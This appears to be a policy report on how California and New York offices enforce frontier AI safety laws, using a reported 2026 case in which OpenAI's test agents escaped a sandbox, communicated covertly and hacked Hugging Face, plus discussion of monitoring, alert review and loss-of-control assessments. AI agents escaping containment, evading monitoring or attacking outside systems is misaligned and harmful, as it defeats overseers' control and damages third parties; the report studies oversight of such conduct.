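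The best evidence for the method may be a draft law on medical AI that the office published on 24 November 2026, about ten months after Doctronic's launch. The draft defines when a clinician's review of an AI's work is "meaningful". According to Nonalgorithmic, checking a sample doesn't count, and neither does a review by someone with too many outputs to read or too little time to judge them.

Frontier developers also promise human review, for instance of what their AI agents do inside the company. An investigator who asked only whether a human was involved would learn far less than one who asked how many actions each reviewer checked, how long they had and whether they could stop the agent.

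## California: a consumer protection office investigates a frontier developer

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to demand evidence of how OpenAI's agents hacked another company, because he can't offer companies a bargain like Utah's, in which the state relaxes a rule and the company shares its data. He sued when he didn't get enough evidence. The suit is the first direct test of whether a consumer protection office can police how a frontier developer tests its models.

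### From the hack to the lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, according to Narayan (2026) in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

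State officials seem to have learned much of this from the news. On 4 August, a group of attorneys general complained in a letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) that OpenAI had never confirmed that its environment was actually isolated. They cited stories from Reuters and Tom's Hardware.

Alabama demanded evidence before California did. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama has no frontier AI law, so Marshall used section 8-19-9 of the state code, part of an ordinary law against deceptive trade practices. His office defined the incident in the subpoena partly by citing OpenAI's blog post about it. OpenAI said it was reviewing the hack with outside advisers and would then give the relevant authorities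 a technical report, KION reported.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in early September. He had unusual leverage over the company because California's attorney general supervises charities and OpenAI began as one. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Google and Anthropic never needed that kind of approval, so the office would have less leverage in a case against either.

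At the end of September, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November. "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," he wrote in his newsletter that week, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

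Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If every competent lab has had agents escape, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than its rivals. This isn't a complete defence, and the state can use the same fact to argue that OpenAI must have foreseen the problem.

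### The lawyers and the laws they chose

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight lawyers below Bonta on its front page. A consumer team is probably running the case, because the two most senior lawyers, Nicklas Akers and Stacey Schesser, have long worked on the office's consumer protection and privacy cases, though the page doesn't name the lawyers' section. Governor Newsom also requested eight positions for enforcing SB 53, but some of these lawyers may be spending only part of their time on the case.

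The front page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still invoke SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets it sue over business practices that violate other statutes.

The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But judges can count violations by the number of people a company misled, and 400 people would be enough to reach $1 million. OpenAI has far more customers than that in California, so the older law could cost the company much more than the one legislators wrote for frontier developers.

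A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. California judges ask whether the interference is substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing the harm against the value of the defendant's conduct. With the nuisance claim, Bonta is asking a judge to decide nearly the same question that SB 53 leaves to developers, which is how much risk is acceptable.

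His other allegations are easier to judge. The table sorts the main ones by the evidence they need; the last column is an estimate.

| What California alleges | Evidence that would settle it | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, and this was misleading | Public statements, monitoring records, staff messages | A consumer lawyer |
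| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | The policies, test plans and approvals | A consumer lawyer |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped | Alerts and network logs | A lawyer working with a technologist |
| OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, so the attack was foreseeable | Security reviews, other labs' practices | Security experts |
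| OpenAI's testing endangers the public | The chance and cost of a worse escape, set against the value of the tests | No agreed method exists |

If California can prove the allegations in the top two rows, it may not need to win the argument about the bottom one.

A hack also suits a consumer office unusually well. Attorneys general have handled data breaches for years, and many private firms can reconstruct a hack from computer logs. In this case, the victim kept records and OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. A case about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would probably have none of these advantages, so a win against OpenAI wouldn't show that the same lawyers could handle such a case.

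### What OpenAI has told the state

OpenAI has already told the office, in response to its questions, that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Eighty incidents at one company look like a pattern to a consumer lawyer, but an engineer would first want to know how many tests OpenAI ran, what it counts as losing control, and how far the agents got each time. Eighty incidents in 100 tests would be terrible, but 80 in a million might even be a sign of good monitoring if OpenAI caught most of them within seconds.

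The state doesn't have those details. It alleges that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knows about and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is obstruction. Companies often answer a broad subpoena narrowly, and investigators usually respond by sending a more precise one. A lawyer who knows how a lab runs its tests can request a particular system's alert history for a particular week, which is much harder to answer by pointing to a blog post. But that expertise wouldn't help if OpenAI declined to hand over the records.

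Because the state has sued, its lawyers can now question OpenAI's engineers under oath and ask a judge to punish a refusal to answer. Offices normally find out what happened before they sue, but Bonta seems to have sued partly to get that information.

### Why SB 53 didn't cover the hack

When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state's position was that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out, because nobody died or was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

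The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, is harder to judge. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading may be too generous to OpenAI, because the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave the test environment or attack another company.

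OpenAI arguably had to report the hack. To establish that, the state would have needed to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, which takes more than getting past a security flaw, and that their behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. Whether a report was required therefore depended on technical judgments about what the agents' behaviour meant, and a developer makes those judgments first when it decides whether to file.

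SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the hack. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways its user hadn't requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and developers would have had to report such incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September, Pho reports, he was saying that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

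The lawsuit shows that an attorney general can use general powers to reach an incident that the frontier law misses. But those powers don't require anyone to report incidents. Bonta could act because Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. If the agents had broken into a company that never noticed, the state would not have known to investigate.

It isn't clear how often that happens. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. They may have already known about theirs, or searched their records only after seeing the news. Either way, the public learned about the escapes because another company's incident had become a scandal.

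### The xAI investigation

In January 2026, Bonta's office opened an investigation of xAI, another frontier developer, after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Within days, Bonta sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. He was still pressing the company in February, when he described his new AI program to Reuters.

The office needed much less technical help to understand what Grok had done. The images were on a public social network, and the people in them could complain. Nobody had to decide how much of this was acceptable, because sexual images of children are illegal however good a company's safeguards are. But to show that OpenAI's testing is dangerous, the state has to explain what could have happened and how likely it was.

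The Grok case does share one difficulty with frontier work. An investigator can't freely test whether a chatbot will make sexual images of children, because a successful test would produce an illegal image. People who test models for biological weapons risk face a similar problem and rely on harmless substitutes and tight security. An office that worked out a lawful way to test Grok would learn something useful about handling dangerous evidence.

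Otherwise the xAI case is poor preparation for reading a risk report. The office may learn how an AI company is organized and which records it keeps, but it wouldn't learn how to tell whether a capability evaluation was any good. An investigation of a frontier developer is therefore weak evidence that an office can oversee frontier risks.

### The Midas Project's allegation

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

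In May OpenAI published the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It promised to assess each new model in four categories and give it a risk tier from one to three in each:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Each release should have had a tier in each of the four categories, 12 in all, but Forlini found none in the system cards.

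OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It did assess the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest rating under that policy. According to the Midas Project, though, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

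A lawyer could check most of this from published documents in an afternoon. The lawyer would need only the framework and three system cards to see whether the tiers are there, and would then read the framework closely to see whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them. If it promised only to assign them, OpenAI might have done so in private, and a short subpoena would show whether it did.

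Reading the documents is also partly enough to judge OpenAI's argument that it did equivalent work under another name. The argument is fairly good for cyber offence, since anyone can see that "critical" is a severe rating. For manipulation, OpenAI might argue that SB 53 doesn't cover its promise, because manipulation isn't on the law's list of ways a model can cause a catastrophe. Evading the developer's control is on that list, so OpenAI's position looks weakest on loss of control. If OpenAI claimed that other tests in its system cards amounted to an assessment of loss of control, the state would need a technologist to evaluate that claim.

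The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own framework, so nobody would have to decide whether the models were safe, and the good-faith defence for false statements shouldn't matter much.

This is close to an ideal case for people who want existing offices to enforce frontier AI laws, but there is no public sign that California has brought an enforcement action. The office may think the allegation is weak, or it may be saving its lawyers for the larger suit. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, and the company could end the dispute by publishing the missing tiers. If the office never acts, that will probably reflect its priorities more than its skills. But if the state doesn't enforce the law even in easy cases, developers won't have much reason to worry about it when violations are harder to prove.

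The missing tiers may also matter to the suit over the hack. KQED reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved. OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 preview the month before. The state's lawyers could ask whether anyone at OpenAI had assessed the risk of losing control of these models before switching off their filters. A missing assessment would be hard for OpenAI to explain in court, though it wouldn't prove that the company was careless.

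### What the Office of Emergency Services can see

Cal OES, which receives reports under SB 53, has been much less visible over the past year. If it gets only the two positions Newsom requested, one recruit such as Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, could provide much of its expertise.

Hugging Face could have reported the hack through Cal OES's public portal. The portal is for critical safety incidents, and the state didn't consider the hack one, but Cal OES could still have read the report. The agency would have received a more useful warning if OpenAI had been required to report earlier escapes, before its agents attacked anyone.

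SB 53 first requires Cal OES to publish information about incidents in 2027, when it must begin issuing a yearly report with anonymized totals. The first report could easily show no critical safety incidents for a period in which OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Readers couldn't tell whether the zero reflected safe developers or a narrow definition. The agency could avoid this by also reporting how many filings it rejected for falling below the threshold, if the numbers are large enough to protect companies' identities.

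The agency may have more useful evidence in the confidential summaries developers send it about the risks of using their own models internally. OpenAI should have sent at least one before July, and it would show what the company told the state about its unreleased models shortly before they escaped. If OpenAI described its monitoring as strong in the summary while engineers were warning that it was weak, the lawyers would have a case over that inconsistency under SB 53 as well as under consumer law.

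The state hasn't disclosed whether Cal OES has shared these summaries with Attorney General Bonta. He could demand copies from OpenAI, but he would be waiting for documents that another state agency already has. Sharing them would cost almost nothing and might help the case more than hiring another lawyer.

### What outcome would count for each view

Consumer protection offices can open cases against frontier developers without a frontier AI law. In June, before the hack, 42 attorneys general jointly subpoenaed OpenAI (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Florida sued the company the same month, alleging that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Alabama and California later issued subpoenas over the hack.

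There is almost no evidence yet that the office's staff can judge risk. California makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for facts that a plaintiff expects to prove later. Much of what the state describes was already public by November. It hasn't published its own technical analysis, though it didn't have to at this stage.

If the state won mostly on internal messages and logs, that would strengthen the case for relying on existing enforcers, especially if the state's own technologists had known which logs to request. The case for specialist bodies would be stronger if the state lost because nobody on its side could rebut OpenAI's account of what was foreseeable, or if it spent a year collecting documents and missed the ones that mattered, though outsiders may never learn about the missed documents.

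A settlement that required OpenAI to hire an outside body to check its test environments would support the third view, as long as the body published its findings and OpenAI didn't choose it alone. In Texas, Pieces was allowed to choose its outside body alone.

Some outcomes would not help settle whether consumer enforcement capacity transfers to frontier oversight. A judge might rule that nuisance law doesn't apply to software testing, or that only the federal government can regulate it. OpenAI could also lose for legal reasons unrelated to how well the state understood its models.

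Winning might also be easier than deciding what OpenAI has to do next. California wants a court order to stop the risky testing. If the order only requires "adequate safeguards", the two sides will be back in court after the next escape, arguing about what "adequate" means. A more useful order might require OpenAI to cut off a test automatically when an agent makes an unapproved outside connection, have staff review every alert within an hour, and let outsiders try to break the test environment before each new model goes into it. The state needs someone who can judge whether an hour is fast enough when hundreds of agents are acting at once.

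## New York: a shared enforcement unit beside a specialist office

From 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect, two state offices will do work that California's attorney general has mostly done alone. DIGIT, the new digital safety office in the Department of Financial Services, will receive developers' filings and write rules. ASSET, the attorney general's new AI unit, will take developers to court. ASSET also handles consumer cases, but DIGIT's RAISE team doesn't, so a shared unit and a specialist office will work on the same companies.

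### What ASSET has to cover

Attorney General Letitia James announced ASSET on 17 November 2026. She said that week that the unit would lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and also work on data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety. According to StateScoop, it will also draft policy proposals and help enforce a law on how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts.

Additional protections for children who use chatbots begin in June 2027, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), so ASSET will have about five months with the RAISE Act before another major law takes effect. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the children's law bans twelve categories of chatbot feature and carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If a judge counted each affected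 child as a violation, penalties for 40 children could reach $1 million, the maximum for a first violation of the RAISE Act. A popular chatbot could have thousands of such users. An elected attorney general will probably find the chatbot cases more attractive, and those cases will often do more obvious good.

ASSET's head previously worked in the Economic Justice Division, which includes ASSET and the office's consumer fraud and internet bureaus. Sharing a division should make it easy for ASSET to borrow investigators for a frontier case, and just as easy for the rest of the division to borrow ASSET's technologists.

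### Who works at DIGIT

On 21 September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire: Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is the deputy director for the RAISE Act and doesn't run DIGIT as a whole.

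Gilman starts with help from existing staff. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that Department of Financial Services staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, with support from the state's information technology and homeland security agencies. Hochul promised more full-time staff "in the coming weeks and months". The state doesn't appear to have announced any technical hires since then, though it may have made some quietly.

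Someone who has run a compliance department knows how companies keep promises on paper and break them in practice. That experience is good preparation for consistency checks, but less so for judging whether a capability evaluation was sound. So far, lawyers lead the frontier work in both offices. If DIGIT's next hires also come from compliance, New York's experience will show whether a dedicated office does better than a shared one, but not whether professional model testers do better than consumer investigators.

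### Registration, fees and readiness

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, 52 days before the deadline for large developers to register. Two days later, Bot Mutiny noted that the portal required a login and that the state had not named any registered companies.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the act's registration section, requires DIGIT to publish a list of the companies that have filed. Anyone can compare that list with the handful of companies known to train models this large to see whether any are missing.

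A developer registers by filing a disclosure statement with its business names, addresses, owners and three contacts. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50% or more, so a developer that listed its shares might no longer have to name any investors.

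None of this gives DIGIT information about any model. But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT could use that phrase to ask each company for, for example, a list of its unreleased frontier models. The list would help DIGIT notice missing risk assessments, which it can't do for models it doesn't know about.

DIGIT's daily fine for not registering adds up to only $365,000 a year, but most developers will probably register anyway because registering is a small burden and refusing would look very bad.

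Large developers will pay DIGIT's costs in "pro rata" shares, though the act doesn't define the proportion. The shares could be equal or based on revenue. If the RAISE team cost $4.4 million a year, the lower estimate of its budget, and eight companies split that equally, each would pay $550,000. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is about 0.1%. The charge covers administering the act and probably doesn't extend to ASSET, which would have to compete with the rest of the attorney general's office for money.

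The department doesn't appear to have published the amount of the charge or any rules implementing the act. Developers may therefore begin in January with only the statute as a guide to how detailed a safety framework has to be.

### What financial supervision would add

A consumer protection office usually starts watching a company closely after something has gone wrong, and stops once the case ends. The Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers continuously. It licenses them, reads their regular filings and sends examiners to inspect their records. It can then privately tell a firm what to fix, without a lawsuit.

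The department also has computer systems designed for this work. By 2027, it plans to handle consumer complaints, licensing, examinations and financial statements on a single platform, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A supervisor could then read a company's filings alongside the complaints about it.

The RAISE Act gives DIGIT some of these tools.

| Tool | How supervisors use it with a bank | What the RAISE Act provides |
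|---|---|---|
| Licence | Can refuse it or take it away | Registration, with no power to refuse it on safety grounds |
| Continuing contact | Regular filings and meetings | Quarterly risk summaries and three named contacts |
| Examinations | Inspect files and systems | None |
| Confidential filings | Keep findings about the bank secret | Incident reports and risk summaries stay out of public records |
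| Orders to fix problems | Can demand changes directly | None |
| Funding by the regulated | Charge banks for supervision | Charge large developers for administration |

Examinations are the most important missing tool. A bank examiner tests whether a bank follows its lending policy by checking a sample of loan files. Similarly, if an AI developer promises to review every alert about its agents within an hour, an examiner could choose 50 alerts at random and check when somebody opened each one. Even if all 50 were opened on time, that would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, but the examiner would know far more than someone who had only read a summary.

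Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as having "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" under the amended act. This is accurate for rulemaking but overstates the enforcement authority, since DIGIT's own penalties concern only registration and unpaid charges. The department has investigative powers under other laws, but it isn't clear that they apply to an AI company that sells no financial products.

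DIGIT could partly make up for this with rules. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), another section of the act, lets DIGIT consider extra reporting requirements, including information about what a company learned after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could ask every developer how many agent tests it ran each quarter, how many times an agent made an unapproved outside connection and how long staff took to notice. California's lawyers lack this kind of context for the more than 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents. Without examinations, though, DIGIT would have to take the numbers on trust. A rule that sent examiners into a developer's offices would probably exceed DIGIT's authority, because the section covers reporting and publication.

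The act's confidentiality provisions have a small drafting problem. They exempt risk reports made under section 1421 from the public records law, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A judge would probably read the exemption as covering them anyway, and DIGIT could easily ask legislators to correct the number.

Even full supervision would not guarantee much. The department's examiners had supervised Signature Bank for years before the department had to close it in March 2023. Supervisors can become too patient with companies they talk to every month. Because their findings are secret, outsiders may not learn of a problem until it is too late to fix.

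### Sharing confidential reports among states

Most states will receive no filings from frontier developers. In September 2026, Narayan proposed a partial remedy in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security. New York could share confidential safety reports with other states, without a new law, over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is particularly worried about models that developers run internally, which are often more advanced than public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards.

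State financial regulators have long used shared systems, and many license mortgage lenders and money transmitters through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System. Narayan's claim that New York needs no new legislation is also plausible, because the RAISE Act allows DIGIT to send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion and doesn't require them to be in New York.

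The reports could have helped Alabama last summer, when its subpoena relied partly on OpenAI's blog post to define the hack. An investigator who had read OpenAI's latest summary of its internal risks could have asked much better questions.

States with their own frontier laws could also benefit from comparing the incident reports they receive. California, New York and Illinois will all receive reports from the same companies about the same incidents. If a developer gave New York one account within 72 hours and California a milder one two weeks later, the states could discover the difference only by comparing the two. A paralegal could do most of that work. The difference might be innocent, since companies learn more in two weeks, but it would be worth asking the developer to explain it.

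Before sending a report to another state, DIGIT would need to know that the state could keep it secret, because New York's public records exemption for the reports doesn't apply in Texas or Ohio. The act also requires DIGIT to take reasonable precautions to restrict reports on internal use to authorized staff, and every extra state adds people and computers that a thief could target. Security that is adequate for mortgage lenders' paperwork may not be enough to protect a description of how a model got around its monitoring.

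The users of a financial platform are also mostly financial regulators. Attorneys general would need access, as would Cal OES.

Developers might respond by writing less. A company can be fairly frank in a summary for one specialist office, but if its lawyers expect dozens of attorneys general to read the summary, it will probably say as little as the law allows. The recipients would also still need staff who could understand it. New York could help them more by sending its own analysis with each report, provided that DIGIT hires people who can write one.

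### How a case would pass from DIGIT to ASSET

Suppose that something like the OpenAI hack happens in March 2027. According to Narayan, OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another but found an unintended way to communicate, then worked together to reach the internet. Imagine that another developer's agents do the same and break into a company's computers, but nobody is hurt. A case would go through roughly these steps:

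1. The developer decides whether the escape is a critical safety incident. If it is, the developer has 72 hours to report it to DIGIT.
2. DIGIT reviews the report and can compare it with the developer's safety framework and latest risk summary.
3. DIGIT decides whether to send the report to the attorney general.
4. ASSET subpoenas the logs, test plans and staff messages.
5. If the evidence shows a violation, ASSET sues.

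The case could easily stall at the first step, because New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, and California's position was that the OpenAI hack didn't qualify. An earlier version of the act was broader and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, covered unauthorized access, misuse of a model and critical control failures.

DIGIT might still learn about the escape from the developer's next quarterly summary. The hacked company could also report it, because the portal must accept reports from the public. But under the New York State Senate text, DIGIT must review the reports that developers submit and "may" review the others.

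At the third step, DIGIT can decide not to share the report, for instance to protect trade secrets or security. It might also withhold a report so that the company keeps talking candidly. The governor appoints the superintendent of financial services, who oversees DIGIT, but voters elect the attorney general, so no official is in charge of both offices and able to settle a disagreement between them. Attorney General James also can't force DIGIT to hand over a report if she doesn't know it exists.

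This matters most when a developer fails to send a quarterly summary at all. Only DIGIT would notice, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

If DIGIT does send the report, ASSET will have to collect most of the evidence itself. New York asks for the same brief incident report as California, and DIGIT can't subpoena more information under the act. DIGIT's experts could explain to ASSET's lawyers why the report is suspicious, but the act doesn't require them to help with a case or testify.

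DIGIT could even make a case harder to win. Suppose a developer tells DIGIT every quarter that its test environments are secure, and nobody there objects. If ASSET later sues over that statement, the developer will say that it acted in good faith and that the state's own specialists found the claim reasonable. If DIGIT reads the summaries carelessly, it might do more damage to a later lawsuit than if it had never received them.

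A court could also block the case for reasons unrelated to either office. Spangler notes that President Trump's December 2025 order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado's experience with xAI shows that even an early lawsuit can stop an attorney general from investigating.

But ASSET doesn't have to wait for DIGIT. Its staff can read published frameworks and system cards, and could have spotted something like the missing risk tiers that the Midas Project found in OpenAI's documents. Spangler also reports that in September James's office publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know about dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. The RAISE Act doesn't protect those workers from retaliation, so they would have to rely on more general laws.

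ASSET can also use older consumer powers. The RAISE Act lets the attorney general seek money but has no provision for asking a judge to make a developer change its testing. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which the office has used against fraudulent businesses for decades, allows a judge to order a company to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct. The RAISE Act leaves such remedies in place, so this part of consumer enforcement capacity transfers to frontier AI oversight almost unchanged.

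The two offices could prevent most of the delays between them with a written agreement. DIGIT could promise to tell ASSET about every missed filing within a week, send it every incident report unless DIGIT gives a written reason not to, and lend an expert to any case that starts from DIGIT's work. The act already lets DIGIT share the documents, so the agreement wouldn't require new legislation.

### What to look for in the first year

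DIGIT must produce yearly reports from 1 January 2028. As in California, the anonymized incident totals could well be zero. The most useful additions would be the number of risk summaries DIGIT questioned, what was wrong with them, how many matters it sent to ASSET and what ASSET did about those matters.

Court judgments will come too late to help. If frontier cases take about as long as the three years California expects for gambling cases, ASSET won't have finished one by then. A year without a lawsuit would also be ambiguous, because the developers might have complied.

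Supporters of existing enforcers would have good evidence if ASSET opened sound investigations from public documents and tips, and if DIGIT referred mostly late filings and broken promises. DIGIT would then seem useful mainly for receiving information and passing it on. The supporters' case would be weaker if ASSET spent the year on chatbots and scams and left referrals unopened.

To support the case for specialist bodies, DIGIT would need to find problems that a good lawyer would have missed, such as a test with reassuring results that the developer ran on the wrong version of its model. The case would be stronger still if developers corrected those problems without a lawsuit. If DIGIT only recorded that the summaries had arrived, New York would have a separate office that did little specialist review.

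The argument for certified outside verifiers would be strong if DIGIT's staff often suspected that a risk summary was wrong but couldn't settle the matter without testing the model, which neither they nor ASSET can do. Verifiers would seem less urgent if DIGIT could resolve most of its doubts by asking the developer for documents.

New York could learn much more by having both offices read the same summaries separately. Eight developers would send 32 summaries a year, few enough for two small teams to read closely. Suppose DIGIT found 12 real flaws and ASSET found 10, with 6 flaws on both lists. DIGIT would have caught 6 of ASSET's 10, or 60%. If it also caught about 60% of all the flaws, there would be about 20 in total. Together the teams would have found 16 and missed about four.

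Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It tends to give too low a number here, since both teams will find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones. An outside expert would also have to confirm that the flaws were real. With the numbers above, the overlap would still show that the two teams were about equally good and that each caught flaws the other missed. If ASSET found only four flaws and all of them were among DIGIT's 15, the state should leave the reading to DIGIT and let ASSET concentrate on lawsuits.
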